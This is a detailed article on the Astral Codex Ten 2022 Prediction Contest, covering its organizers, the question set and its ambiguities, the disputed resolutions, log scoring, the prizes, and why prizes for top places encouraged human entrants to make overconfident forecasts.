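# The Astral Codex Ten 2022 Prediction Contest: launch, format and question set

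## How the contest began and who ran it

The Astral Codex Ten 2022 Prediction Contest was a forecasting competition for readers of *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. According to the blog's *Who Predicted 2022*, 508 people gave percentage chances to 71 yes-or-no questions about 2022, including whether Russia would invade Ukraine and whether the Dow Jones would end the year above 35,000. Two graduate students, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, ran the contest using questions that Alexander had already answered publicly. Some of the questions were his own, and the rest came from the news site Vox and the commentator Matt Yglesias.

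Entrants submitted probability forecasts, giving each statement a chance between 0 and 100% of turning out true. In Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*, for example, Alexander gave a 60% chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine. Russia did invade, but that alone does not make 60% a mistake, because a forecaster who gives many statements a 60% chance should expect about four in ten to turn out false. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts and a method of grading them together, and the contest grew out of a disagreement about that method.

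### Alexander's yearly predictions

Alexander had published a list of predictions for every year since 2014 and graded each list when the year was over. The lists covered both public affairs and his private life. The 2021 list had 108 entries, including the Tokyo Olympics happening on schedule (70%), Bitcoin passing $100,000 (40%) and Alexander playing in a Dungeons & Dragons campaign (70%).

He graded himself on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. To check this, Alexander sorted his predictions into groups by their probability and counted how many in each group had come true. He turned low numbers round first, so that a 20% chance of something happening became an 80% chance of it not happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* gives these counts for the 103 predictions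 that had a clear outcome:

| Stated probability | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 6 | 54% |
| 60% | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| 80% | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 95% and 99% | 8 | 0 | 100% |

In most rows, more predictions came true than Alexander's confidence levels implied, so he called himself very slightly underconfident. The exception is the 60% row, where about 13 of the 22 predictions should have come true and 11 did. If the questions were independent, luck alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in four. Alexander saw no consistent pattern in the errors and did not plan to change much because of them.

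The 50% row is also odd because a prediction and its opposite both get 50%, so whether the prediction counts as right or wrong depends on which of the two the author happened to write down. Alexander said his readers argued every year about whether these predictions meant anything.

### The organizers' objection

Marks gave an extreme example of that oddity in the contest's rules, which he wrote with Neyman's help. Suppose that for every basketball game in a year, he picked one of the two teams at random and gave it a 50% chance of winning. About half of his picks would win, so he would be almost perfectly calibrated, but readers would learn nothing about basketball from his forecasts. The statistics site FiveThirtyEight had a basketball model that was also very well calibrated, but it gave higher probabilities to the teams that were more likely to win. Marks called the quality missing from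 the 50% forecasts "informativeness", or perhaps accuracy.

A scoring rule can measure calibration and informativeness together. It is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number, so that anyone can add up the numbers and compare forecasters who answered the same questions. One common example is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not; lower is better. The random picker of basketball teams is off by 0.5 in every game and so scores 0.25, whoever wins. Now take a second forecaster who gives every favorite 70%, in a league where favorites do win 70% of the time. The squared gap is 0.09 in seven games out of ten and 0.49 in the other three, for an average of 0.21. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and the second has the better score. (The contest itself used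 a different, logarithmic rule.)

The condition about the same questions matters. In *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who blogs about forecasting, argued that people who make up their own questions cannot learn from any number how well they are doing, because they can choose easy or hard ones. In his 2021 list, for example, Alexander gave a 1% chance that the world would average fewer than 50,000 official COVID cases a day in December. A list full of such questions would earn almost anyone a very good Brier score. Mowshowitz also thought calibration was only a small part of making good predictions. His remedy was to review the reasoning behind each forecast, while Marks preferred to have many people forecast from one list.

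### From the 2021 comparison to a contest

A small comparison of this kind already existed. Alexander published his 2021 list late, in April. Mowshowitz then went through it, as he did every year, stating whether he would buy, sell or hold at each of Alexander's probabilities, and often the level at which he would stop. In the same year SimonM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, compared Alexander's forecasts with the prices on prediction markets. These markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. For example, if a contract that pays one dollar if Bitcoin passes $100,000 trades at 23 cents, the market's forecast is about 23%.

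When 2021 was over, SimonM added Mowshowitz's forecasts to the comparison and scored the two forecasters and the market on the 19 questions for which he had a market price. Alexander's Brier score was 0.20, Mowshowitz's was 0.16 and the market's was 0.14. Nineteen questions is a very small sample, and one question accounts for more than half the gap between Alexander and Mowshowitz. Alexander had given a 70% chance that the Dow would end the year above 37,500, and Mowshowitz had lowered that to 20%. The index finished near 36,500.

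The design was also flawed, as Marks and Alexander both pointed out, because Mowshowitz had read Alexander's numbers before giving his own. He could keep the numbers that looked sensible and change only those that looked wrong. But seeing them could also make him less accurate. Alexander had given 70% to the statement that medical authorities would not generally recognize vitamin D as an effective COVID treatment. Mowshowitz thought the right figure was 85 to 90% before he adjusted for Alexander's view, but he went only to 75% because he was reluctant to depart far from a reasonable person's odds. The statement proved true, and he concluded that his unadjusted figure had been right. His score therefore partly reflected Alexander's judgment, and it is hard to know how well he would have done alone. He also objected that "buy to 75%" had meant only that the true figure was at least 75%, and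 that SimonM had needed to guess some of his probabilities afterwards.

Marks saw that the flaw would do less harm with more people. If Mowshowitz and another reader had each gone through Alexander's list independently, they could have compared themselves fairly with each other, though not with Alexander. The contest followed this plan. Alexander entered too, and every other entrant had the same advantage of seeing his probability next to each question. He later noted that everyone else had been able to see his answers while he saw nobody's.

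Marks had first run a prediction contest among a handful of friends, prompted by Mowshowitz's forecasts and SimonM's first comparison. It went well, and he asked Alexander to let him and Neyman run one for the blog's readers. Marks later gave SimonM 40% of the credit for the contest's existence, but admitted that he had made up the numbers behind the estimate.

Alexander introduced Neyman and Marks as "amateur statisticians", although Neyman was a graduate student at Columbia who studied algorithms for getting people to report what they believe and for combining many such reports into one. He had also written an introduction to scoring rules on his blog, *Unexpected Values*, and Marks referred curious entrants to it. Marks was a graduate student in mathematics at Harvard. By January 2023, according to Alexander, Neyman was on leave to do research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI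 systems to do what people intend, and Marks spent most of his time on the same subject and on teaching programs for student AI safety groups. Alexander supplied the questions, the audience and the announcements. Neyman and Marks handled the form, the data and the scoring, and Marks told entrants to report problems through a form and not to email Alexander.

### From launch to results

Alexander graded his 2021 list in late January 2022; the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), which carries audio versions of the blog's posts, lists the grading post under 26 January. He promised new predictions for the following week and published them on 1 February 2022, with the invitation to the contest at the end of the post. A third-party archive of the blog gives that date under the entry *Manifold Markets*, and christian's *Scott Alexander's 2022 Predictions* (2022), a notebook about the list on the forecasting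 site Metaculus, has the same date. Alexander later recalled asking for entries "last January", which was slightly off.

A co-founder of Manifold Markets, a new play-money betting site, announced in the comments under the launch post on Astral Codex Ten that the company had opened markets on all of Alexander's predictions that were in the contest. Alexander had given Manifold itself a 30% chance of still being alive and active at the end of the year.

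Entries closed at noon Pacific time on Monday 14 February 2022, which gave readers just under two weeks to enter. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine ten days later, so everyone had answered the questions about Ukraine, inflation and share prices before the invasion. Marks and Neyman had promised to withhold the full data for at least a month after the deadline, because several hundred forecasts on events with live betting markets might have moved the prices. They also promised not to trade on the data until it was public.

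The data came out five weeks after the deadline, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). Anyone could download a public version or apply through a form for the individual forecasts. Alexander offered recognition and a prize to any reader who could combine the forecasts more accurately than Marks and Neyman had.

Alexander announced the results in January 2023, in a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) released as audio on 26 January. By then he was already taking entries for a second contest. In a post that the podcast carried on 20 December 2022, he wrote that his yearly predictions had outgrown the blog, now that Mowshowitz, Manifold and the contest's organizers were all doing their own versions.

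### What the organizers wanted to find out

Marks presented the contest to readers as a chance for bragging rights. "I think I'm better at making predictions than you, dear reader," he wrote, and said he now had a way to show it. Before the deadline, Alexander passed on a reminder in Astral Codex Ten's *Two Small Corrections And Updates* that described a wider purpose. The organizers planned to compare aggregates of the readers' predictions with prediction markets. An aggregate combines many people's forecasts into one, most simply by averaging them. The organizers added that the data probably had much better uses they had not thought of yet, and asked for suggestions.

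By the time the results came out, Alexander described the aim as replicating earlier findings about forecasting. One came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his research team, who had identified "superforecasters", people whose forecasts were consistently and unusually accurate. If that accuracy came from lasting skill rather than luck, superforecasters should also do well on a new set of questions. Some of Tetlock's superforecasters agreed to enter so that Alexander could test them against everyone else.

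He also wanted to test the "wisdom of crowds", the claim that the average of many ordinary people's guesses is at least as good as an expert's. The usual explanation is that some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less if everybody leans the same way, which was a real possibility here because all the entrants could see Alexander's number.

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the information available to traders. Anyone with a more accurate estimate than the current price can profit by trading, which moves the price toward that estimate. If so, individuals should be able to beat a prediction market only by luck. This requires traders to have enough at stake to make such trades, and Manifold's markets were new and used play money.

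Alexander set out these aims after the scores were in, but there is little sign that he picked them to suit the results. The comparison of crowds with markets was public before entries closed, and the superforecasters had to meet the same deadline as everyone else.

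## Choosing, wording and resolving the questions

Marks and Neyman took their questions from the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander published 92 numbered predictions of his own and then went through two lists by other people. One list came from *22 things we think will happen in 2022*, which Matthews, Piper and Samuel (2022) wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox. The other was Yglesias's list of 30, from *Predictions are hard* in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He kept to the subjects he regularly covers there, so his list leans toward Congress, the economy and foreign policy.

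For each borrowed prediction, Alexander either kept the original probability or changed it, and entrants saw both numbers. The two numbers are the same on 25 of the 36 borrowed questions that reached the organizers' public score sheet. These matches are limited evidence of independent agreement, because Alexander mostly kept Yglesias's figures, believing that Yglesias understood the subjects much better than he did. At least one of Alexander's numbers came from betting markets. Matthews had given the film *Belfast* a 55% chance of winning the Academy Award for Best Picture, but mentioned that betting markets had it at about 30%. Alexander was not supposed to check markets, but he used the 30% figure, so entrants who followed the same rule still saw the market's estimate.

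### How 144 predictions became 67

| | Alexander | Vox | Yglesias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions in the launch post | 92 | 22 | 30 | 144 |
| Left out as private, or about his work or blog | 56 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Left out as overtaken by news | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Merged or missing for other reasons | 2 | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| On the score sheet | 34 | 18 | 18 | 70 |
| Scored | 34 | 17 | 16 | 67 |

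The 56 private items, several of which Alexander had redacted, covered topics such as friends' pregnancies, his medical practice and the blog's income. Of the three items overtaken by news, two were about whether Justice Stephen Breyer would retire from the Supreme Court and one was about rebels capturing Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital.

Two of the next 15 questions each combine predictions from two sources. Yglesias and Vox had both predicted that the Democrats would lose both houses of Congress, so the organizers asked about it once. They also put Yglesias's forecast on a Russian invasion of Ukraine in a note beside Alexander's question, which was about a "major flare-up" worse than any in the past five years. The contest therefore never scored anyone on whether Russia would invade, although Alexander later gave "Will Russia invade Ukraine?" as an example of its questions.

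The other 13 are absent from the score sheet. They include whether the Beijing Olympics would take place on schedule, whether President Biden's Build Back Better bill would pass, and whether the US and Canada would reach an agreement on lumber. Another was whether the cheapest Bored Ape, a digital collectible, would fall below its "current price" of $203,000. A reader pointed out on launch day that the price was already $320,000.

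The published question totals differ. Marks told entrants in the rules that there were 74 events to predict, while Alexander gave the total as 71 in the results post on Astral Codex Ten (2023). The score sheet lists 70 questions and has scores for 67. The three without scores are two disputed questions and a duplicate of the question about Emmanuel Macron's reelection in France, which came from both Vox and Yglesias.

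One of the four questions that make up the gap between 74 and 70 was whether Norway would win the most medals at the Winter Olympics. An entrant who posted some of his answers in the comments on Astral Codex Ten gave Norway a 30% chance, so the question was on the entry form, but it is not on the score sheet. The Games ran from 4 to 20 February, so people could watch the medal table while they filled in the form, which would have been a good reason to drop the question. The other three cannot be identified.

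Alexander's 71 is harder to explain. He wrote that 61 of the 71 questions had a prediction-market price and ten did not, but the score sheet has market scores for 58 questions and none for nine. The contest's log score for a question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a 50% forecast scores about 0.693. Alexander gave 40.2 as the total for someone who answered 50% on every question, which is 58 times 0.693. The comparison of people with markets therefore uses 58 questions. Adding the three blanks makes 61, so he probably used a count from before the organizers removed them. One question without a market price is still unaccounted for.

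### What the questions covered

The table gives examples by subject, with the probabilities that entrants saw.

| Subject | Statement | Vox | Yglesias | Alexander | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | Democrats lose their majorities in the House and Senate | 95% | 90% | 90% | No |
| | Supreme Court overturns *Roe v. Wade* | 65% | – | 60% | Yes |
| | Liz Cheney loses her primary | – | 80% | 80% | Yes |
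| Elections abroad | Emmanuel Macron reelected in France | 65% | – | 65% | Yes |
| | Bongbong Marcos elected in the Philippines | 55% | – | 60% | Yes |
| | Viktor Orbán loses power in Hungary | – | 60% | 60% | No |
| Conflict | Major flare-up between Russia and Ukraine | – | 40% (invasion) | 50% | Yes |
| | No military conflict between China and Taiwan | – | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Economy and markets | Inflation for the year below 5% | – | – | 90% | No |
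| | Bitcoin above $100,000 | – | – | 20% | No |
| | Federal Reserve raises rates more than three times | – | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| COVID | A variant not yet known exceeds 25% of cases | – | – | 60% | No |
| | Some country still has under 10% vaccinated by 1 November | 70% | – | 95% | Yes |
| | China officially abandons its zero-COVID policy | – | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Science and technology | SpaceX's Starship rocket reaches orbit | – | – | 90% | No |
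| | 2022 is warmer than 2021 | 80% | – | 80% | Yes |
| | AI discovers a drug promising enough for clinical trials | 85% | – | 85% | Yes |
| Prediction markets | Manifold Markets is still alive and active | – | – | 30% | Yes |
| | A new legal US market at least half the size of Kalshi | – | – | 5% | No |

Eight of Alexander's 34 scored statements came true, compared with 23 of the 33 borrowed ones, for a total of 31 out of 67. Vox and Yglesias listed things they expected, all with probabilities of at least 55%, while Alexander also listed things he thought very unlikely. Seven of his statements had probabilities of 5% or less, and none came true. Such questions do little to separate good forecasters from average ones, because an entrant who answered 1% on one of them beat an entrant who answered 5% by only 0.04 points.

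### Overlapping questions

Many of the questions also depended on the same events. Entrants gave separate probabilities that Jair Bolsonaro would be reelected president of Brazil and that Lula would be elected. They were the leading candidates, so someone who put Lula at 70% and Bolsonaro at 30% got credit twice for one opinion. The two inflation questions asked whether the rate would be below 5% and below 3%, so a rate above 5% made both answers no.

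The two questions about Taiwan look like another such pair. One reader said Alexander contradicted himself by giving a 5% chance of a flare-up worse than any in 50 years and a 90% chance of no military conflict. Another reader replied that China could fire a few shells at an empty part of Kinmen, an island that Taiwan controls, which would be a military conflict but not the worst flare-up in 50 years. The questions therefore differ, but a year with no conflict or major flare-up would resolve both.

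Besides the question about losing both houses, there were two on whether the Democrats would lose at least two Senate seats (80%) and whether they would lose fewer than six (80%). When Yglesias graded these three forecasts in Slow Boring, only "fewer than six" had come true. He blamed the other two on very crude extrapolation from history, since the president's party almost always loses ground in midterm elections. Entrants who made the same mistake lost points on both questions.

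Alexander himself overlooked this kind of dependence. He thought Vox's 95% for losing both houses was too high because it implied a 97.5% chance of losing each one, which is true only if the two results are independent (0.975 × 0.975 is about 0.95). Readers objected that a party that loses the House is also likely to lose the Senate. If the chance of losing the House is 96%, and the chance of losing the Senate given that loss is 99%, the chance of losing both is also about 95%.

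Questions on different subjects were also linked. The contest had questions on inflation, interest rates, share prices and cryptocurrencies, which tend to move together. Ryan Kupyn, who won, later explained that he had expected an invasion of Ukraine to disturb inflation and asset prices, and had set those answers accordingly.

A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how much information is lost when questions are related. If n questions come in groups of m, and scores within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.2, the contest's 67 questions would be worth about 48 independent ones; with a correlation of 0.5, about 34. These correlations are only illustrations, and the real groups were uneven, but luck on one or two big events still counted for more than it would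 have in 67 unrelated questions.

### The question about AI

The statement "AI will discover a new drug promising enough for clinical trials" came from Vox, which gave it 85%, and Alexander kept that figure. The entrants' forecasts averaged roughly 76%, and the market's forecast was about 71%. Individual answers on the score sheet range from 5% to 99%. Marks and Neyman resolved the question as yes, without naming a drug on the sheet.

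Some of that spread must come from the word "discover". On launch day, one reader asked whether AI would have discovered a drug if people chose the disease target and the set of molecules to search, and software then helped filter the candidates and saved a few weeks. Entrants who would count that had reason to answer close to 100%, while those who wanted the software to do most of the work had reason to go much lower. One entrant gave 50% because he did not think AI was advanced enough, which suggests he had the stricter meaning in mind. The phrase "promising enough for clinical trials" is also loose, since it does not require a trial to begin or a regulator to allow one.

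The contest allowed only yes or no, whereas Vox also gave partial credit when it graded its own predictions. Vox's *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (2022) counts 12 predictions as definitely correct and another two as at least partly right, which leaves eight, not the six in the headline. "Partly right" would be a natural verdict on a drug that people and software had found together.

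Even with perfect wording, a single question could show very little about anyone's ability to forecast AI. If the answer is yes, a forecaster who gave 85% assigned that outcome only 1.4 times the probability of one who gave 60%, which is very weak evidence that the first understands the subject better. In this case, the difference may only reflect different readings of "discover".

### Objections to the wording

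Readers found similar trouble in many other questions within days of the launch. One of them offered three meanings for "Starship reaches orbit":

- The rocket reaches the height and speed of an orbit but deliberately stops short of entering one.
- Its position and motion are those of an orbiting object at some moment, even if it never completes a circuit.
- It goes all the way round the Earth, or intentionally releases a working payload that does.

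The choice greatly affected the forecast. The same reader later gave about a 70% chance to a flight that reached the altitude of many orbits without entering orbit, and about a 5% chance to SpaceX getting everything right and going further.

The question about overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion, raised a similar problem. The Supreme Court had replaced much of its reasoning in a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and readers disagreed about what "overturn" would mean. The Court might uphold Mississippi's restrictive law in the pending *Dobbs* case, or it might say outright that no right to abortion existed. One reader gave a 75% chance of a ruling for Mississippi and a 25% chance that *Roe* itself would be overturned.

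Neither ambiguity caused a dispute at the end of the year, because Starship did not reach orbit in any sense and the Court overruled *Roe* explicitly. But entrants had already interpreted the same questions differently in February, so their scores partly depended on how they had guessed at Alexander's meaning.

Readers also asked which measure of inflation Alexander had in mind. Two of Yglesias's predictions specified the consumer price index for November 2022 compared with a year earlier, but the score sheet omits both and has only "inflation for the year". Alexander's answers conflicted unless they referred to different measures. He gave an 80% chance of inflation under 3% and a 50% chance that the consumer price index would rise by more than 4%.

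The 2021 version of the question about remote work at Google had caused an argument. In the comments on *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, a manager at Google said that staff could work from home during the pandemic but would need to apply for permission afterwards, and that Alexander had therefore scored the question wrongly. Another commenter thought that only the current policy mattered. The 2022 wording, that Google "widely allows remote work, no questions asked", did not settle whether a temporary policy counted. The prediction-market questions were hard to resolve for a different reason. One reader asked how anyone would measure whether a new market was half as big as Kalshi, since most of these companies did not publish their trading volumes and the only common measure he could find was a ranking of website traffic.

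The organizers fixed the unemployment question by adding "in December", and one of them asked in the comments whether any other questions looked suspect. Alexander confirmed that the questions about prices and approval ratings referred to their values on 1 January 2023.

### The three disputed resolutions

After Alexander sent the prize emails, a participant pointed out mistakes in how the organizers had resolved the questions. Three rulings were in doubt, and Alexander honored the winners under both sets of rulings.

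The first concerned Yglesias's prediction that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, would announce "retirement plans". Yglesias counted it as true. But Pelosi had said only that she would step down as the Democrats' leader, and she kept her seat in Congress, so Alexander judged the statement false as written. Yglesias's reading was natural. A columnist in The Washington Times (2022) had also predicted that Pelosi would announce her retirement, with Hakeem Jeffries taking over as leader, and marked the forecast correct and "too easy".

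Vox had predicted that the Biden administration would set the social cost of carbon, the government's estimate of the damage from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, at $100 or more. The administration had announced plans that might lead to that figure but had not adopted it. Vox gave itself partial credit, but Alexander again ruled the statement false as written.

The score sheet leaves both questions unscored instead of following him. Alexander had done much the same with unclear items when he graded his 2021 list. Leaving such questions out is a reasonable compromise because nobody loses points for choosing the wrong meaning, but it also helps entrants who understood the text correctly and were badly wrong. The decision made a large difference to confident entrants. Someone who gave Pelosi's retirement 99% would score 0.01 if the answer was yes, 4.61 if it was no, and would get no score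 if the organizers dropped the question. Alexander reported that the corrections moved most people by only a few places, but a few very confident entrants by a few dozen.

A better version of the Pelosi question might read: "Between 15 February and 31 December 2022, Nancy Pelosi will publicly state that she will resign from the House of Representatives or not seek another term. Giving up a leadership post does not count. The organizers will rely on a statement from her or her office." This wording specifies which job is meant, what she has to do and by when, and whose statement will decide the result. It also covers the most likely ambiguous case, in which she gives up a leadership post but stays in the House.

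The third dispute arose because the organizers missed a fact; the wording was adequate. Yglesias had predicted that at least one official of cabinet rank would resign. Marks and Neyman first resolved this as false, overlooking Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, whose post had cabinet rank. The score sheet has the corrected answer, yes. Lander had announced his resignation on 7 February 2022, a week before entries closed, but the average forecast was still about 70%, the same as the figure printed beside the question.

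## Entry rules, scoring and prizes

The entry form, a Google form, listed the events and included the printed figures, and entrants typed in their own number for each event. Marks's rules allowed entrants to take the earlier forecasts into account. Entrants also had to follow two restrictions that Alexander had set for himself. They could spend at most five minutes researching any question, and they could not look at prediction markets, which he thought "would spoil the fun".

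Marks and Neyman could close the form at the deadline, but they had no way to enforce either restriction. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked whether people who had already seen market prices could still enter, and another replied that the bigger question was how anyone would know. Manifold's co-founder asked readers to fill in the form before visiting the company's markets. But anyone who read the comments before entering could have seen market prices anyway, because other commenters quoted betting odds of 85% for the Republicans to win the House, 75% for the Senate, and 83% for the Supreme Court to uphold Mississippi's abortion law.

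Five minutes of research was enough to improve on some of the printed probabilities. One reader spent the time on the Senate and noticed that the Democrats were defending no seats in states that Trump had won. The reader thought only Georgia was more likely than not to change hands, and put the chance of the Democrats losing at least two seats well below the printed 80%. The Democrats did not lose two seats. Kupyn, the eventual winner, did no research. He said a few minutes of it rarely improved his forecasts because he tended to give recent news too much weight.

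### Default answers and visible forecasts

If an entrant left a question blank, the organizers filled in Alexander's probability, so everyone had a score on every question. This prevents a common problem in forecasting competitions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that people who may choose their questions can improve their average Brier score, where lower is better, by avoiding uncertain ones. A perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on an event with a 50% chance, but only 0.09 on average on an event with a 10% chance. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 can therefore expect to improve it by skipping everything between 20% and 80%. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in skipped questions with the median of everyone's forecasts, which is close to the contest's use of Alexander's probabilities.

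Skipping could still be sensible, because it let entrants use Alexander's predictions where they had nothing to add. PPV, who tied for third place, skipped "all the questions I would clearly be average or worse at", and said there were a lot of them. A blank form would have matched Alexander's score, 37.96 on the corrected score sheet, and beaten about half the entrants.

The defaults and visible forecasts also meant that the entries were not independent. Alexander gave Manifold Markets a 30% chance of surviving the year and lost 1.20 points on that question, and nearly three-quarters of the individual scores for it on the public score sheet are also exactly 1.20. The sheet does not show who typed 30% and who left the question blank. The market's forecast was about 91%, but if it came from Manifold itself, few traders had reason to bet on the company closing, because their play-money winnings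 would have disappeared with it. People departed from Alexander's forecasts more often on familiar subjects, and only about one in five matched his 90% for inflation below 5%.

Some of the copied numbers were poor. The most common answers on the score sheet are the printed ones, 60% for Orbán losing power and 65% for Macron winning. But one commenter wrote that sensible people in Hungary mostly expected Orbán to win narrowly, and another reported that *The Economist*'s model gave Macron a 90% chance.

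The default answers also added to Alexander's disadvantage in going first because, as he complained in a footnote to the results, other entrants could fall back on his numbers for any question they skipped. One reader had asked him to put the next contest at the top of the post, so that people could try the questions before seeing his numbers. For 2023 he collected a first round of 3,295 "blind mode" answers, which Astral Codex Ten then published for people entering the second round.

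### How the log score works

Written as a formula, with ln for the natural logarithm, the log score for an event given probability p is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower totals are better. These are some of Alexander's own results:

| Statement | His probability | Happened | Probability he gave to the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship reaches orbit | 90% | No | 10% | 2.30 |
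| Manifold Markets is still alive and active | 30% | Yes | 30% | 1.20 |
| Biden's approval rating is above 50% | 40% | No | 60% | 0.51 |
| Macron is reelected | 65% | Yes | 65% | 0.43 |
| Fewer than 50,000 COVID cases a day worldwide in December | 1% | No | 99% | 0.01 |

An answer of 50% loses 0.693 points however the question resolves. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the questions are treated as independent, a forecaster who finishes 0.693 points ahead of another gave twice as much probability to the year's full set of outcomes.

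The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% lowers the penalty by about 0.10 points if the event happens and raises it by 2.30 if it does not, so it is worth doing only if the true chance is above 96%. Six questions account for 11.5 of the average entrant's 39.3 points: Starship, the Dow above 35,000, inflation below 5%, a new COVID variant of concern, and two about Democratic losses in Congress. None of the six came true, although Alexander had given each at least a 75% chance.

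Logarithmic scoring has to exclude answers of 0% and 100% because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone who gave 0% to an event that happened would have an infinitely bad total, regardless of their other answers. The highest scores for a single question on the public sheet are 4.61, the penalty for giving 1% to what happened. This suggests that the organizers either accepted only answers from 1% to 99% or adjusted more extreme ones to fit.

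The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means entrants get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an entrant believes the chance is q and writes down p. The expected score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and lower is better. Its slope is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, where the score is at its minimum. An entrant who believes 60% has an expected score of 0.67 if they write 60% and 0.86 if they write 85%.

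### The prizes

In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten promised the winner a free subscription and "eternal glory", which realistically meant a mention in one of the blog's open threads. It offered nothing for second place. Marks told anyone who wanted more than "fake internet points" to consider betting in a real-money market.

Alexander later decided to recognize the top five. Because he honored the winners under both the original and the corrected resolutions, seven people shared the five places:

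| Place | Name | Background | Earlier forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Ryan Kupyn | Forecasting researcher at Amazon | Professional |
| 2nd | Thomas S. | Finance, with a background in physics | None, apart from occasional trading on prediction markets |
| 3rd | PPV | Manual laborer and occasional trader | None |
| 3rd | Skerry | Finance, with a background in economics | The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's research program, and some market trading |
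| 4th | Andreas H. | Geography student | Not stated |
| 4th | Johan Kjeldgaard-Pedersen | Runs the Copenhagen office of a consulting firm | The firm offers forecasting |
| 5th | Haakon Riekeles | Economist and Oslo city councillor | None, apart from bets on elections |

Alexander also named several people who had finished lower, including some well-known forecasters, so there was some glory outside the top five.

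### Why prizes for top places reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who want the best expected score. An entrant who wants to finish first is not trying to maximize their expected score, because a bad result is no worse for them than a mediocre one.

An entrant who believes an event is 60% likely but answers 85% gains 0.35 points if it happens and loses 0.98 if it does not, compared with answering 60%. If five questions all depend on this event, so that they come true together or not at all, exaggerating on all five gives a 60% chance of gaining 1.74 points and a 40% chance of losing 4.90, an expected loss of about 0.9 points.

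However, the gamble may be attractive in terms of rank. A total of 34.95 on the score sheet beats about 87% of entrants. Improving it by 1.74 points would raise that to about 96%, while worsening it by 4.90 would lower it to about 28%. If only the top few places count, that drop makes no difference.

This kind of bet depends heavily on the questions being related. With five unrelated questions, each with a 60% chance, the probability of gaining the full 1.74 points is only 8%, because all five independent events have to happen. The contest had several groups of related questions, so it offered unusually good opportunities for it.

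Sempere and Lawsen used simulated tournaments to measure the incentive to distort forecasts. In one, a forecaster who knew the true probability distribution for each of five questions competed against about 30 less accurate players. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time when deliberately distorting two of the five.

They also simulated a tournament with ten yes-or-no questions. Some skilled players answered honestly, while equally skilled players randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. The players who gambled reached the top five most often. The honest skilled players did so least often, even less than the unskilled players, who sometimes got lucky. This tournament used Brier scores, under which the penalty for a wrong answer of 100% is only 1 point. The same gamble would have carried a larger penalty in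 the ACX contest.

In the simulations, the incentive to distort any one answer shrank considerably after about ten questions. The contest had 67, which should have helped, but it also had 508 entrants competing for a few places. A reader discussing the 2023 contest on Astral Codex Ten considered an extreme case in which 3,000 players predict 50 coin flips. He thought each player should gamble on about a dozen flips and leave the rest at 50%. The chance of guessing 12 flips correctly is one in 4,096, so roughly one player in a field of that size would manage it. Gambling on all 50 would be a mistake, since nobody would get close to a perfect record and every wrong guess would lower the score heavily.

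By the same reasoning, players in a field of 508 should gamble on about nine questions. Moving nine answers from 50% to 99% and getting them all right saves 6.1 points. In the actual contest, that would have lifted a middling entry into the top 3% but left it almost three points behind the best total on the sheet, so an entrant needed good forecasts as well as a lucky gamble to win.

### What entrants said they did

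According to the entry form, "there is no strategic advantage to putting anything other than your honest predictions". Zach Stein-Perlman, a forecaster at the research group AI Impacts who finished eighth, called this "totally false" in his contest pseudonym, which was more than 100 words long. He wrote that he was making his answers overconfident because he cared only about his chance of doing very well. He offered to let the organizers exclude him from their analysis, and said he would have answered honestly if Alexander had asked for honesty instead of promising eternal glory.

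A commenter under the launch post had the same idea and reported skewing every answer toward a few specific guesses about the future. Both described their plans before they knew how the year would turn out, so their accounts are more reliable than explanations given after a win.

Kupyn said afterwards that he had tried to maximize his chance of winning, which he modeled as the probability that his predictions were accurate divided by the number of competitors with similar ones. He therefore looked for likely outcomes that few others would predict. He thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he moved his answers on the linked questions about inflation and asset prices further than he would have if he had considered each alone, since "last place was no worse than second". He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not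 invaded.

The score sheet suggests a milder gamble. Alexander gave the winning score as 25.68, counting only questions with a market price, and one anonymous entry on the sheet has exactly that score. If it is Kupyn's, these were his answers on four of the questions he had in mind:

| Statement | Alexander | Winning entry | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major flare-up between Russia and Ukraine | 50% | 60% | Yes |
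| Dow above 35,000 | 90% | 80% | No |
| Inflation below 5% | 90% | 70% | No |
| Inflation below 3% | 80% | 40% | No |

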